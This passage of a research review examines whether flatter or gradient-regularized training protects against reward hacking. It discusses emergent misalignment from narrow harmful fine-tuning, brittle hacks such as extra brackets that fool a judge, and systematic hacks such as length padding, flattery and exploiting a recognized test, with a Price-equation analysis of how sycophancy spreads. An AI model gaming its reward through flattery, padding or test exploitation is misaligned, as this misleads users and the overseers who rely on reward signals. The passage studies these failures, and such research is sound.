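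The theory applies only near local minima of the regret, and at a minimum that isn't the best one it also needs a condition on the variance of the estimated regret, which has to be checked separately. The results also depend on the training settings. Elliott and colleagues used the settings that most often produced both transitions, and when they reduced the discount on later rewards, training skipped the corner stage.

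### Broad misalignment as the more stable solution

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found another case in which the less wanted behaviour was more robust to changes in the weights. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model learns only the task in the training data. The general solution was more efficient and more stable.

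According to a post on the same research, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, "efficient" means the general solution reached a lower training loss, even after accounting for the size of the change to the model. "Stable" means its performance held up better when the researchers perturbed it in various directions. They used a KL penalty to get the narrow solution, and when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the general one. In the comments, the researchers said they had not yet explained why the general solution is more stable.

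The result shows that robustness to such perturbations does not always indicate good behaviour. It is only loosely related to reward hacking, though, because the training was supervised, the examples were already harmful, and both solutions are misaligned.

### Brittle and systematic hacks

Supporters of flat training can reply that the hacks people find in learned judges and reward models tend to be sharp. The extra brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment are small details that don't affect whether an answer is right. Kim and Sim liken hacks in image generators to adversarial examples. They argue that a steep reward pushes the generator into isolated regions that people don't prefer, and that smoothing the reward removes those regions. Their sharpness measurements fit this account.

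Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient norm rose as the policy began to hack its judge, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the two-response example, the slope grows about 38-fold as the hack's probability rises from 0.7% to 50%, then falls by the same factor as the hack takes over. The same happens when a good answer replaces a bad one. In their summarization runs, the gradient also jumped while the reward was rising quickly and shrank once the reward levelled off. A rising gradient can therefore be a sign that the policy is changing, but a low gradient later doesn't rule out that the policy has settled on a hack.

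The reply also covers only brittle hacks, which lose their score when some small detail of the response changes. A systematic hack exploits a feature that many responses share, such as length, flattery or a test that the policy can recognize. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 for every word. Adding one word hardly changes the score, so the difference in reward between neighbouring responses is almost right, but a policy can gain 0.5 by expanding its answers from 100 words to 600. If a weight increases length at a steady rate, the return has a constant slope along it, so the gradient penalty is the same everywhere and has no effect on that weight. Once answers reach the maximum length, the return levels off and the policy is at a flat, wrong maximum.

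This kind of error is realistic. Elliott and colleagues cite studies in which reward models learned to prefer longer responses or lists. They argue that a reward model will tend to learn such a simple pattern if the pattern fits people's choices almost as well as a more complex account of quality. No one has tested whether these preferences produce flat maxima in real training runs, but they are plausible examples of the property that Ackermann and colleagues had not seen in any proxy.

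A systematic feature can spread through a policy without any steep peak in the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in the average level of a trait over one training step is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(\omega, s), \qquad \omega = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s_0)}{\pi_t(a\mid s_0)},$$

where $s$ is the trait's score for a response $a$ to a prompt $s_0$, and $\omega$ is the factor by which training changes that response's probability. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, without a second term that is zero for traits that depend only on the text.

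For a tabular policy and a small natural-gradient step of size $\eta$, $\omega$ is about $1 + \eta(\tilde R - J)$, so the trait changes by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde R, s)$. If the trait is the reward itself, the change is about $\eta$ times the reward variance, which equals the squared natural-gradient norm. Suppose half of a policy's responses flatter the user and score 0.7, while the rest score 0.6. With $\eta = 1$, flattery rises from 50% to about 52.5% after one step and to 99.3% after 50 steps. The reward variance never exceeds 0.0025, so the policy looks fairly flat throughout.

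Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. On separate questions, the researchers measured sycophancy as the effect of a wrong suggestion on the model's answers. The covariance closely tracked the measured change in sycophancy. They didn't measure flatness, and their reward had no errors to exploit, but the experiment shows that the equation can track changes in a systematic trait, even one that the reward doesn't directly target.

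The experiments on flatter training cover the two kinds of hack very unevenly:

| Hack | Kind | Evidence that flatter training helps |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus brackets and invented tags | Brittle | Direct: gradient regularization kept the policy accurate in Ackermann and colleagues' judge experiments |
| Fine detail in generated images | Brittle | Indirect: scores from other reward models mostly improved in Kim and Sim's experiments |
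| Nonsense strings of the right length | Systematic, since any string of that length scores well | Weak: evolution strategies avoided the hack, but Qiu and colleagues didn't measure flatness |
| Formatting at the expense of correct answers | Systematic | Some: gradient regularization raised accuracy on school mathematics |
| Longer or more flattering answers | Systematic | No direct test |
| Recognizing and exploiting a test | Systematic | No direct test |

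Ackermann and colleagues' other results may partly reflect resistance to systematic hacks, but their evaluation can't fully show this. On AlpacaFarm, the model that supplied the preferences also judged the results. If that model was biased toward long answers, the reward model could learn the same bias, and a policy that exploited it would get a higher win rate. The summarization experiments have the same limitation because they treat the larger reward model's scores as ground truth.

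The formatting result is the best evidence that flatter training can help with a systematic error, since an answer can keep the right format however its wording changes. But a response needed both the right format and the right answer to earn the full proxy reward, so the honest solution also maximized the proxy. Gradient regularization only had to keep the policy from concentrating on the formatting reward, which was easier to earn. When the hack is flattery or exploiting a flawed test, the proxy can reward it more than the honest answer, and a better optimizer would then find the hack sooner.
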